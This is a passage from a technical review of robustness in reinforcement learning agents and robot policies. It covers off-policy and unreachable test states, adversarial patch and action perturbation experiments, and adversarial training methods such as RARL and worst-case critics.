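- **On-policy states** are those the victim reaches, with more than some tiny probability, by following its own policy from the start.
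- **Off-policy states** are those that some other policy could reach from the same start, but the victim's own does not.
- **Unreachable states** are valid, but no policy can reach them unless someone changes the environment.

In their illustration, an agent on a grid must move right at every step, either straight or diagonally. It can never reach the top left corner from its fixed starting square, although an agent placed in that corner could still reach the goal.

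Under one definition, an agent does well in a set of states if, in all of them, V* − V^π is small and the agent's estimate of the value is close to the return it actually gets. This is called *repetition* for on-policy states, *interpolation* for off-policy states and *extrapolation* for unreachable ones. An ordinary test score measures only repetition.

Attacks on actions and attacks by opponents lead to off-policy states, while changes to the layout or physics can produce unreachable states. The distinction matters for diagnosis because only an unreachable state is certain to be new to the victim. The victim may have visited off-policy states while exploring in training, and an outside tester cannot tell whether it did.

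Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states in three ways. In the simplest, the agent plays normally for a while, takes k random actions and then regains control. In *human starts*, the agent takes over partway through a game that a person has been playing. In *agent swaps*, it takes over from another trained agent. Random actions may end the episode before the agent regains control. Another agent may also play just like the one being tested, so the tester has to check that the handover states differ from those the tested agent reaches on its own.

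### A game with one line filled in

The victim agents played Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns points the first time it covers each segment. Contact with any of five enemies ends the episode. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game so that they could change its contents as well as the screen image. The agents were DQNs with several later improvements and learned from the screen image.

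For the off-policy tests, the agents took over after 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps. The random disturbance lasted 10 or 20 actions, and the human starts came from four people who played 30 games each. For the unreachable states, Witty and colleagues made one of five changes before play began:

- removed one to four enemies
- moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path
- added a line segment
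- filled in one to four segments, as if the player had already covered them
- started the player on a different square, away from the enemies

The last two changes did the most harm. The agent mostly stood still and often hadn't covered a single segment when the episode ended. In one example, filling in one segment cut the reward to about a tenth of its previous value. Episodes were consistently shorter after changes to the board than after random actions or a handover.

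Filling in a segment can hardly have made the game harder. The enemies in this version follow a fixed timetable whatever the player does, so an agent that repeated its usual moves would lose little more than the points for the filled segments, at most 4 of 88. V* therefore barely falls, and the policy accounts for nearly all of the drop in score.

For other changes, V* is less obvious, so Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent under each one. The agent trained with different starting squares collected 90 per cent of the baseline reward, so those states were still worth most of the normal amount. The agent trained with enemies removed collected only 14 per cent. Repeating the usual moves would have been at least as safe with fewer enemies, so the true V* cannot have been that low. The benchmark agent had learned badly, which shows that one retrained policy can give a very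 loose lower bound on V*.

In normal play, the victim's own estimates were slightly too high about as often as slightly too low. In off-policy and unreachable states they were always too high, and the larger the overestimate, the less reward the victim collected. A tester can compare the victim's estimate with its actual return without knowing V*. This comparison doesn't show whether the state or the policy is at fault, because a victim can also overestimate its return in a state where no policy could do well.

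Witty and colleagues then compared the activations in the network's last layer with those from training. The changes that did the most harm also produced the activations furthest from any in training, as though the situation were new to the network. Unusual activations are not a reliable sign of harm, however, because Gleave and colleagues' harmless random opponent also produced them.

The simplest and most effective change to training was to begin every episode with 50 random actions. An agent trained this way collected almost twice as much reward as the ordinary agent from human starts and after all five changes to the board, and it also did better in normal play. With one enemy moved, it did nearly as well as the agent trained for that condition. Training for longer raised the score in normal play but slightly reduced it in changed states, where some smaller networks did better than the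 full-sized one.

The random openings help identify the cause. The game is deterministic and always starts the same way, so an agent can score well by learning one long route. An agent trained with openings of fifty random actions experienced many routes, and it handled the states that had defeated the ordinary agent much more easily.

### Restoring an attacked state

The Amidar example shows what random changes do. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an adversary leaves a victim in worse states than random errors of the same size would. The victim was OpenVLA-OFT, a *vision-language-action* policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction and returns commands for a robot arm. The policy outputs commands in chunks of eight, and five chunks last two seconds.

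The adversary added a small patch, covering 5 per cent of the image, to both camera views. With the patch present throughout, the success rate fell from 91 to 9 per cent on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks, and from 94 to 20 per cent on another set, LIBERO-Goal. These figures mix two effects, since the patch misleads the policy at every step and also leaves the arm and the objects in unusual positions. To isolate the second effect, Wu and colleagues did the following:

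1. They ran an episode with the patch and found its *onset*, the first of two consecutive chunks in which it changed the commands by more than a random patch nearly ever does.
2. They saved the simulator's state at the onset and one, two and five chunks later.
3. They restored each saved state, removed the patch and let the same policy continue with the steps it had left.
4. They did the same for undisturbed runs and for three matched controls, saving every run at the same points of the same episode.

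One control used a patch of the same size with random content. The other two changed the commands directly, which makes them random action perturbations in the terms used for budgets. At each chunk, Wu and colleagues measured how far the adversarial patch had moved the commands, averaged over all their components, and gave the control run an error of the same average size in a random direction. They drew a new direction for every chunk in one control and kept a single direction for the whole episode in the other.

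Restoring a state exactly turned out to be difficult. A standard snapshot of the LIBERO simulator leaves out three things, and any of them can make a resumed run diverge from the original:

- **The gripper controller's internal command.** Without it, the first command after the restart could differ by 0.148 on the normalised scale.
- **The observation the policy was about to receive.** Wu and colleagues stored the original camera images and joint readings and used them for the first decision.
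- **Variables that determine where fixtures stand and how the simulator draws them.** Without them, some pixels differed by up to 198 out of 255 even though the saved physics was identical.

Without these corrections, the results would combine the effect of the restart with the effect of the attack. Wu and colleagues tested checkpoints by restoring the state and letting the run continue unchanged. They used only checkpoints from which the run reproduced the original commands, ended at the same step and had the same outcome.

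### How many attacked states were recoverable

The table shows the percentage of LIBERO-Long episodes that the victim completed after the interference stopped.

| Interference stopped | Adversarial patch | Same size, one direction | Same size, changing direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| 1 chunk later | 70.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 chunks later | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
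| 5 chunks later | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 |

The undisturbed runs succeeded in every episode in the comparison, so the victim had enough time left. After five chunks, it recovered in 25 of 69 episodes when the adversary had chosen the errors, in 62 when the errors were replaced by others of the same size, and in 60 when the replacements also had a constant direction. The recovery rate was 50.7 percentage points lower with the adversary's errors than with the constant-direction errors (95 per cent confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). On LIBERO-Goal, the recovery rates were 39.3, 93.3 and 85.4 per cent, in the same order.

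Size and persistence therefore explain only a small part of the damage. The adversary's errors tended to point the same way from one chunk to the next, but the second control's errors were even more consistent and did far less harm. The remaining explanation is the choice of direction. A random direction spreads its error over every component of the command, while the adversary's errors may have concentrated on the few that mattered at that moment. Adding the adversary's errors from one episode to the commands in another would show how much the harmful direction depends on the situation.

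Wu and colleagues also found the effect in the original OpenVLA, which outputs one command at a time instead of planning in chunks. They repeated the test with the random patch as the only control. After the same two seconds, OpenVLA recovered in 3.0 per cent of episodes following the adversarial patch and 42.4 per cent following the random one. However, it shares most of its network with the policy that plans in chunks, so this is not an independent confirmation.

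### What the patch experiment leaves open

The attack altered observations, but the recovery rates also apply to an attack on actions in which the adversary sends the same commands directly. The arm and the objects respond only to the commands they receive, so they would reach the same states, and a policy that decides from its current observation would then recover equally often. The budget limited the patch, not the change in the commands, so the 36.2 per cent figure does not show what an adversary could do with a given b.

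Recovery rates also depend on how the victim was trained. OpenVLA-OFT learned by copying demonstrations, and a policy trained by trial and error may recover more often from the same states. A tester can reuse the protocol on any policy, but should check how that policy was trained before comparing its recovery rates with OpenVLA-OFT's.

The larger omission is that Wu and colleagues did not estimate V*. They measured one policy's recoverability and ran no other controller from the saved states, so their results show only that the adversary found states that were worse *for this policy*. They note that no object left the workspace and that every failed episode ran out of time. This is weak evidence that a better policy would have succeeded, since an object can be out of the gripper's reach while still in the workspace, and most unfinished tasks end by running out of time. Their recovery adapter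 does not fill the gap either, because they tested it only on states from which the original policy could already recover.

### Giving the same state to other policies

In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison, but for ordinary errors rather than errors caused by an adversary. They collected 2,000 situations in which a simulated robot arm had gone wrong, rebuilt each one by replaying the same commands from the start, and had six policies try to finish the task. The table covers the 200 test situations on RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, grouped by the policy whose mistake caused them.

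| Policy that made the mistake | Situations | Its own recovery rate | Best other policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 24 | 17.8% | 58.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 37 | 19.8% | 70.3% |
| SmolVLA | 83 | 17.3% | 61.5% |
| π0.5 | 56 | 15.2% | 67.3% |

The best possible recovery rate from SmolVLA's mistakes is at least about 61 per cent, so most of these states were recoverable. The policy's own recovery rate is at least 44 points lower than that.

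Li and colleagues selected the situations in a way that exaggerates the contrast. They took them from episodes the policy had failed and discarded any point from which it later recovered, so its own recovery rate was bound to be low. They also kept only situations that four of the policies had solved in between 2 and 18 of 20 attempts, which removed those where recovery was nearly impossible. A tester who wants to know in what share of attacked states the policy is at fault should choose the sample before seeing which policies recover.

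When Li and colleagues took the best of the six policies for each situation, recovery reached 95.6 per cent on RoboTwin and 91.8 per cent on LIBERO. Figures selected this way are biased upwards. If six policies each had a true success rate of 50 per cent and five attempts, the best observed rate among them would average about 77 per cent through luck alone. Picking the best policy with half of the attempts and measuring it with the other half avoids this bias.

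The LIBERO situations are closer to action perturbation, because in 127 of the 200 test situations Li and colleagues had added random errors to the arm's movement commands during the first 150 steps and then stopped. A policy's normal score was a poor guide to how often it recovered. UnifoLM completed more tasks than π0.5 from the usual start (98.8 against 94.2 per cent) but fewer from the disturbed situations (48.0 against 64.4 per cent).

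### Faulty joints and misled memories

In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy succeeded. They used no matched control and no second controller, so the decline could come from worse states, a larger gap or both.

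Their friction tests are better evidence about the policy, because a stiff joint can still reach every position and the task remains physically possible. When they increased the friction in one joint 150-fold, π0.5's average success rate fell from 96.6 to 61.4 per cent. Adding a module that corrects the policy's commands raised the rate to 66.6 per cent on the same faulty arm, and from 46.6 to 63.0 per cent when the fault was in the third joint, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable. With the second joint locked, every version failed every time, as would happen if the fault had made the tasks impossible.

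Jo and colleagues also found that locked joints and random command errors lead the arm into clearly different sets of states. A good recovery rate after one kind of interference is therefore weak evidence that the arm will recover well from the other.

Some victims carry a memory from step to step, and an attack can damage that too. World-model agents, such as the Dreamer agents whose sensitivity Young and Pugeault measured, learn to predict how their surroundings will change and keep a running estimate of the situation. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) altered the images received by four agents of this family, in some tests only during the first half of the episode and in others only during the second. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score at every attack strength, the most robust agent averaged 0.71 across five kinds of attack confined to the first half and 0.78 when they were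 confined to the second. Under random noise, it scored 0.94 in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues infer that early attacks corrupt the agent's memory, which then misleads it after the images are clean again. That is possible, but an early attack may also make a robot fall before it has found its balance and leave it on the floor. The two effects can't be separated using the scores, which cover the whole episode, including the attacked half. A tester could separate them by restoring the state at the moment the attack stops and running the agent twice, once with the memory it has and once with a memory rebuilt from clean images of the same situation. If the agent does much better with the rebuilt memory, the original memory was at fault.

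### Why random changes defeat some victims and not others

In Amidar, small random changes were enough to ruin a well-trained agent, which should have survived if victims fail only in rare states that an adversary has to search for. But the simulated runner coped with random and lifeless opponents, and OpenVLA-OFT recovered from most random errors as large as the adversary's. Both should have suffered much more harm if victims fail anywhere off their usual path.

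Both can be true, because victims differ in the share of nearby states they handle badly. Random tests estimate that share, but an adversary needs to reach only one of these states. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, 10 to 13 per cent of episodes with random errors ended in failure after five chunks, so the share was small but not zero. The adversary raised the failure rate to 64 per cent. The Amidar agent evidently handled a large share of nearby states badly for at least two kinds of change.

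One possible reason it was so large is that the most harmful changes to the board in Amidar produced unreachable states, whereas a random opponent or a random command leads to states that the victim could have met in training. This fits the Amidar results, in which random actions and handovers did less harm than changes to the board.

Narrow training is the other strong candidate explanation. The Amidar agent always started from the same position in a deterministic game, while the runner had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against many versions of its opponents. The benefit of 50 random opening actions is direct evidence for this explanation, and that benefit extends to unreachable states, which no amount of exploration could have visited.

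Random errors may also cancel out, unlike a filled segment. A robot arm pushed left and then right ends up near where it began. Constant errors do not cancel. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a robot's successes fell from 22 out of 36 to none as a constant vertical offset to its commands grew. But that offset lasted for the whole task. In Wu and colleagues' two-second test, errors in a constant direction did barely more harm than errors in a changing one, so cancellation cannot account for much there.

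The performance measures also differ. A robot that loses two seconds and then finishes its task counts as a full success, while an Amidar agent loses points for every segment it fails to cover. The change to the board also comes before play begins, so it can affect the whole reward.

Learning from images is a less convincing explanation. OpenVLA-OFT also works from camera images and withstood most random errors, while Lim and Soh's box-carrying robot received exact positions and still froze.

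Experiments on a single game could separate most of these explanations. A tester could train one Amidar agent from the usual start and another from random openings. Both agents would then face random actions, the same number of actions chosen by an adversary, and random changes to the board. Several other controllers would continue play from each resulting state to estimate V*.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
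|---|---|
| Board changes ruin both agents, and random actions ruin neither | Unreachable states are the problem |
| Random actions and board changes ruin only the agent with the usual start | Training was too narrow |
| Only the adversary's actions ruin the agents | Weak spots are rare, and random tests miss them |
| The other controllers fail as well | The states are bad, or all the controllers share a weakness |

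Ten random actions and one filled segment have no common unit, so the tester should match the disturbances by how far they move the victim from its undisturbed course.

### When a failure is one of generalisation

A large gap after an attack does not by itself mean that the policy has failed to generalise, because a policy that plays badly everywhere also has a large gap. The split therefore uses the growth of the gap rather than its size. A victim may also fail in a state it visited thousands of times in training, and more varied experience may not solve that problem.

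There is a good case for a failure of generalisation when the victim has a small gap in its normal states, another controller with the same information succeeds from the attacked state, and such states seldom or never occurred in the victim's training. The developer can check the last point against the training records, but an outsider usually can't and has to rely on unreachable states.

Robot simulators make it easy to create states that no sequence of commands could produce, sometimes by accident. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) tests recovery by displacing the gripper, sliding the target object sideways or tipping it over in the middle of a task, always within limits that keep the task possible. A cup that topples with nothing near it may be one of these unreachable states. Li and colleagues avoid this by letting every deviation arise from the robot's own movements. Their approach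 suits a test for action attacks better, because an adversary that only alters commands can't topple the cup from a distance.

Swapping agents mid-run can supply states that are new to the victim but known to be manageable. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) has an agent take over from states on other agents' more successful runs. The other agent did well from that state, so a good continuation exists, and its return gives the lower bound on V* without any extra search.

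If the developer still has the victim's training set-up, one more experiment can test the diagnosis directly. The developer divides the states in which the victim failed into two groups, continues training a copy of the victim on episodes that start in the first group, and tests it on the second. If the copy now recovers from states in the second group, the victim lacked training in that kind of situation. If it recovers only from the states it trained on, it has memorised them. If it improves on neither group, the developer should recheck whether any controller could have succeeded and whether the policy's inputs contain the information it needs.

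## Training a policy to withstand interference

When a victim fails in a state that another controller could have handled, better training may fix the problem. The usual remedy is *adversarial training*, in which an adversary interferes with the agent while it learns. The agent learns little from a weak adversary and may never learn the task against a very strong one, so the adversary's strength has to suit the agent.

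### The best policy against its worst adversary

Adversarial training searches for the policy with the highest worst-case return W, which is a *max-min* problem:

the maximum, over all policies, of [the minimum, over all permitted adversaries, of the expected return]

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes.

| Route | Return without interference | Return under the worst interference |
|---|---|---|
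| Along the wall | 10 | 2 |
| Down the middle | 9 | 7 |

Max-min training favours a path down the middle over the path along the wall that ordinary training favours. Nie and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulated maze where the agent pushes a ball to a goal. Ordinary TD3 learned a path close to the wall, where a small error in the force could send the ball into it, while their robust version kept a safe distance.

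The minimum over adversaries is inside the maximum over policies, so the policy has to perform well against an adversary tailored to it. Training methods differ mainly in what they substitute for this adversary, because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network in a large environment.

### Taking turns with an adversary that pushes

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced RARL, a method that trains a second policy as the adversary. The adversary pushes on chosen points of the robot's body, such as Hopper's foot or the middle of a pole on a cart. These pushes change the physics but not the agent's commands.

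The interference used in training takes the form of forces because errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, additional forces act on the robot's feet, against the direction of motion. An agent that withstands well-aimed pushes should therefore also cope with some incorrect mass and friction values, even if nobody has listed them all in advance.

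The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, and the two take turns:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent for a number of iterations.
2. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary.
3. Repeat until neither changes much.

The adversary has to keep learning, since the agent could otherwise specialise in beating one pattern of pushes. In the cart-and-pole task, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright. The cart then had to speed up more and could run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm because the cart could have slowed down.

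Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. On Half-Cheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker, the RARL policies had a higher average return even with no interference. On Hopper, the higher average seems to reflect fewer poor training runs, because the best policy from each method scored about the same (3,590 with RARL and 3,614 with TRPO). On Half-Cheetah and Walker, the best RARL policy scored 7 to 8 per cent higher than the best TRPO policy. RARL policies were also more robust to changes in the robot's mass or the floor's friction after training.

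### Replacing an action or blending it

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary alter the agent's commands directly. They defined two kinds of interference, each controlled by a number α between 0 and 1. The agent's action is a, and the adversary's is ā.

- **Probabilistic:** the environment receives a with probability 1 − α and ā with probability α.
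- **Noisy:** the environment always receives (1 − α)a + αā.

Suppose commands run from −1 to 1, the agent picks 0.6, the adversary picks −1, and α is 0.1. In the probabilistic version, the environment receives 0.6 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. In the noisy version, it always receives 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.44. The average command is 0.44 in both. But if a car has to steer at least 0.2 to clear an obstacle, the probabilistic adversary makes it crash 10 per cent of the time, while the noisy one never does. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy one to a constant force, such as extra weight.

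In the noisy version, the adversary changes the command by α(ā − a). The possible change depends on the action the agent picked, so α is not a budget b. With α = 0.1, the adversary can shift a command of 0 by 0.1 in either direction, and it can lower a command of 1 by 0.2 but not raise it.

The two versions also call for different policies. In the probabilistic version, the two players' actions never combine within a step, so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable, and some deterministic policy is optimal. In the noisy version, the optimal policy may have to be random. Suppose α is 0.2 and a car can steer at most 0.3 to either side but needs 0.2 to clear an obstacle. If the adversary steers the opposite way, the car steers only 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18 and crashes. If the adversary steers the same way, the car steers the full 0.3 and gets past. A car that always goes left crashes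 every time, while one that picks a side at random crashes half the time, provided the adversary cannot see the choice first.

### One number in place of a list of physics

The probabilistic version is also a way of training for uncertain physics. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the agent experiences an environment with

(1 − α) · P(s′ | s, a) + α · P(s′ | s, ā)

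Each possible adversary defines one such environment, with its own rewards mixed in the same way, and the optimal policy is the one with the best worst-case performance across these environments. This method requires only α, whereas older methods for uncertain dynamics require a list of the environments to prepare for.

The set contains only disturbances that the agent's own motors could produce. A gust from the side may push a robot in a way that no combination of its joint commands could, so a robot following the optimal policy for this set may still fall over. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot handle every worst case.

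### What the guarantee covers

For small problems, Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm that provably solves the probabilistic version. In each round, it computes the agent's best policy against the current adversary, finds the most harmful action in every state, and moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards that action. Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.99 for full steps (η = 1) and 0.999 for η = 0.1, so the smaller steps need about ten times as many rounds. They expect small steps to be less sensitive to errors.

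For robots, they replaced the exact calculations with neural networks based on DDPG. One network is the agent, one is the adversary, and a third, the *critic*, estimates Q for the two acting together. The guarantee no longer applies, and they describe the result as a heuristic. In theory, it should not matter in the probabilistic version which side trains more between the other's updates, but in practice, giving the adversary more updates than the agent lowered performance.

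The settings were chosen on Hopper and reused on other MuJoCo tasks. On most tasks, both versions beat ordinary DDPG, with the usual physics and also when masses were changed and random actions were mixed in. On Inverted Pendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for that task or the settings did not suit it. The noisy version was harder to tune, and small changes to its settings could change the results radically.

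In another experiment, the adversary was included in the learning rule but did not alter the agent's actions while the agent collected experience. The noisy version kept most of its benefit without encountering disturbed situations. The probabilistic version needed the adversary both in the learning rule and during the collection of experience.

The main experiments use random actions and changed masses, which are not chosen to exploit a policy's weaknesses. The results therefore show that these agents tolerate ordinary disturbance, but provide little evidence about their worst-case performance.

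### Training against a gradient attack

An adversary that calculates its perturbations needs no training. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents on Lunar Lander while applying MAS, the myopic gradient attack, at every step. They repeated the gradient steps until the action stopped changing, then projected the perturbation to fit within a budget of 1. They trained seven agents with the l1 norm and seven with the l2 norm, for 15,000 episodes each.

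| Agent | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l1 attack | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Trained under l1 attack | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Ordinary, l2 attack | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| Trained under l2 attack | 1.74 | 2.00 |

On this scale, anything below 1 means the lander crashed or flew out of the frame. Training restored nearly all of the lost reward, though the l2 agents earned about a fifth less reward in normal conditions.

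The hardened agents did better under attack than without it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the perturbations made the agents explore more. That could explain why they learned to land well, but not why they landed worse once the attack stopped. A simpler explanation is that the agents had trained only under attack, so undisturbed flight was unfamiliar to them.

The choice of test attack is another reason for doubt. Against PPO agents, MAS follows the slope of the policy's own probability curve, which does not show which direction is harmful. Because the agent controls that curve, training can also teach it to output curves from which MAS calculates harmless perturbations. Tan and colleagues tested the agents only against MAS at the training budget, and that test cannot distinguish this effect from real robustness. They leave other attacks to future work.

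### A second critic for the worst case

Optimal Adversary-aware Policy Iteration, the method that Nie and colleagues published in 2025, uses no adversary network. It learns a second action value, Q_adv(s, a), which is the return if the environment receives a now and the most harmful adversary interferes at every later step. The update that defines it is

new Q_adv(s, a) = expected reward + γ × the expected value of [the minimum, over all δ of size at most b, of the average of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)]

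where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. The rule that turns one estimate into the next is a *Bellman operator*, and this one differs from the usual one only in the minimum.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the policy outputs a command of 0.5. The estimated values in that state are 4 for a command of 0.3, 10 for 0.5 and 9 for 0.7. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary update gives the action a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the adversary can shift the command by 0.2 either way, the new update gives it 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The new update thus lowers an action's value, even before any interference occurs, if the action leads to a state where a small shift in the command could do serious harm.

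As with W, repeated updates settle on the same answer from any starting guess, because the update is a *contraction*, meaning that it multiplies the largest gap between two guesses by at most γ. Taking the minimum over δ cannot widen the gap. If two guesses differ by at most d everywhere, then at the δ that minimises one guess, the other is at most d above that minimum, so their minimums also differ by at most d.

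The agent then improves its policy by choosing in every state the action with the highest minimum of Q_adv(s, a + δ) over δ. Nie and colleagues prove that this never lowers the worst-case return in any state, and that alternating the two steps leads to the max-min policy. The last step of their proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which is not valid in general because an agent that moves after seeing δ can correct for it. Keeping the maximum outside the minimum seems to repair the proof without changing the conclusion.

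### Two aims that pull against each other

An agent trained only for the worst case may do poorly in normal conditions, so the practical versions keep an ordinary critic as well. The TD3 version maximises

ω · Q(s, a) + (1 − ω) · Q_adv(s, a + δ*)

where δ* is the perturbation that minimises Q_adv. A weight ω of 1 would be ordinary training, and Nie and colleagues used values between 0.4 and 0.6. Values near 0.6 worked better against random noise, and values near 0.4 against strong attacks.

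Each critic supplies a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy's weights. The two gradients conflict when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, and the method then removes from each the part that opposes the other. For example, in a policy with two weights, an ordinary gradient of (2, 0) conflicts with a worst-case gradient of (−1, 1).

| | Ordinary gradient | Worst-case gradient | Average, with ω = 0.5 |
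|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| After projection | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

A small step along (0.5, 0.5) improves the ordinary value but leaves the worst case unchanged, because it is at right angles to (−1, 1). A small step along (0.5, 1) improves both. On Ant, the TD3 version scored 6,228 without interference and 2,853 under the strongest attack. When Nie and colleagues left out the projection, the scores were 5,587 and 2,127. The PPO version does not use the projection.

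### Where the theorems stop

The proofs assume exact values in every state and an exact minimum over δ. A neural network only approximates the values, and correcting its estimate in one state can disturb its estimates in others, so the updates are no longer guaranteed to converge. Nie and colleagues search for the minimum with 15 to 20 gradient steps, which may end at a local minimum. Their printed formula adds the gradient where it should subtract it, so anyone who reimplements the search should check the sign.

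The weight ω changes the objective, so a policy that maximises the weighted sum is not necessarily the max-min policy, even if it is computed exactly.

The training data may matter most. Both versions collect experience with the agent's own actions, plus the usual exploration noise, and use δ* only in calculations. This prevents an adversary from ruining every training episode. But the worst-case return depends on the states that a long attack leads to, and these may be rare in the data, so the second critic has to extrapolate there.

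### What the second critic achieved

Nie and colleagues ran experiments on two simple tasks, Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, and on five simulated robots, four of which appear in the main results. The strongest attack in these experiments minimises Q_adv, which they learned separately for each victim.

| Algorithm and task | Ordinary, no attack | Hardened, no attack | Ordinary, strongest attack | Hardened, strongest attack |
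|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 2,964 | 3,135 | −114 | 523 |
| PPO, Walker | 4,324 | 4,705 | 1,319 | 1,936 |
| PPO, Hopper | 3,180 | 3,413 | 1,473 | 2,575 |
| TD3, Ant | 5,548 | 6,228 | 719 | 2,853 |
| TD3, Walker | 3,953 | 4,725 | 740 | 1,172 |
| TD3, Hopper | 3,155 | 3,618 | 621 | 914 |
| TD3, Half-Cheetah | 9,745 | 12,088 | 2,941 | 3,228 |

The hardened policies did better in every row, with and without the attack. They also beat policies trained with random action noise, and a PPO variant that used an ordinary Q-function in place of Q_adv.

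Performance under attack improved in all seven comparisons, but most of the gains are uncertain. Only PPO on Hopper and TD3 on Ant improved by more than three standard errors, and the other five improved by about two or fewer. On Half-Cheetah, the gain of 287 is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Nie and colleagues also tuned b and ω for each task, a step with no equivalent in ordinary training.

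The hardened policies are still far from safe. In six of the seven rows, the strongest attack cuts their return by more than half.

The method roughly doubles the training time for PPO and nearly triples it for TD3, mostly because of the search for δ*. On Walker, TD3 took 1.9 hours and the hardened version took 5.4 hours for the same number of steps. However, the hardened version learned faster per step and matched the ordinary policy's normal return after 2.7 hours.

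### Paying for robustness in normal conditions

Without interference, no policy can, by definition, have a higher return than the best ordinary policy. When adversarial training improves the normal return, as it did in most of the experiments of Pinto and colleagues, Tessler and colleagues, and Nie and colleagues, the ordinary training run must have failed to find that policy. The adversary may have helped by making the agent explore. A developer whose ordinary policy is already close to the best possible should expect adversarial training to lower the normal return.

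Training an agent to withstand interference can greatly lower its score when there is none. Nie and colleagues also trained agents with the two methods of Tessler and colleagues, using the settings recommended in the original paper, and reported the better of the two scores for each test. On Ant, these agents scored 705 without interference, against 5,548 for ordinary TD3. On Hopper, where Tessler and colleagues had chosen their settings, the scores were much closer, at 2,865 against 3,155 for TD3. Poor tuning may therefore explain much of the failure on Ant, but a method that needs new settings for every robot takes a lot of work to use.

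Percentage drops can hide such a failure. On Half-Cheetah, the strongest attack cut these agents' return by 54 per cent, from 1,461 to 676, and ordinary TD3's by 70 per cent, to 2,941. These agents look more robust by percentage, but ordinary TD3 still earned far more under attack. A robot that never moves would lose nothing under most attacks, so a test should report the return as well as the drop.

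### Adversaries that are too strong and games that do not settle

If the adversary can always make the agent fail, every policy scores equally badly and the agent has nothing to learn from. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable for this reason. The same problem probably explains why earlier work on trained adversaries could fine-tune an already trained victim but failed to train a new one.

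Training two learners against each other can also fail to converge, even when neither is too strong. Suppose the agent adjusts a number x to increase xy, while the adversary adjusts y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both follow their own gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, they spiral outwards, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from the solution as when they started. If they alternate updates instead, the spiral stops growing, but they still circle the solution without reaching it.

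With neural networks, each player's objective has many local optima. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) gives this as the reason the solution is typically difficult to find, and proposes a game in which both players also try to keep their actions random. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) uses several adversaries instead of one, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adapts the perturbations.

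*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the RARL variants did badly on safety and efficiency in driving tests, probably because the adversary became too strong for the agent to recover. The most successful version partly fixed this by having each player learn from an average of past strategies and by giving the adversary an extra, partly cooperative reward, so that it no longer gained only from the agent's losses. The resulting agent was robust and safe, and its results varied less between tests.

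It also drove more conservatively than an ordinary agent. Adversarial training is meant to make an agent somewhat cautious, but the max-min objective ignores how likely interference is. Suppose a cautious route lowers the score by 1 point in every episode and prevents a loss of 10 points whenever someone interferes. If interference happens in one episode out of 1,000, the cautious route gives up 1 point per episode to save an average of 0.01. The max-min policy takes it anyway. That may be right against an attacker who can interfere at will, but it is too cautious for a gear that seldom slips. A smaller α or a larger ω makes the agent less cautious.

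### Robust to one change and fragile to another

An agent may learn to withstand only the interference it trained against. The clearest case is the defended Go programs, which learned to counter particular rings of stones but lost to new ones. It is harder to say whether such training can make a policy worse against other disturbances.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found evidence that training agents against worst-case changes to their observations can make them less robust to other changes. She compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained by SA-DDQN and RADIAL, two methods that protect against small worst-case changes to pixels. She altered the images without using any policy's weights, for instance by brightening them, rotating them by a few degrees, or shifting them by a pixel or two. The ordinary agents held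 up better over a wide range of strengths. One range of brightness changes made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but hardly affected the ordinary agent.

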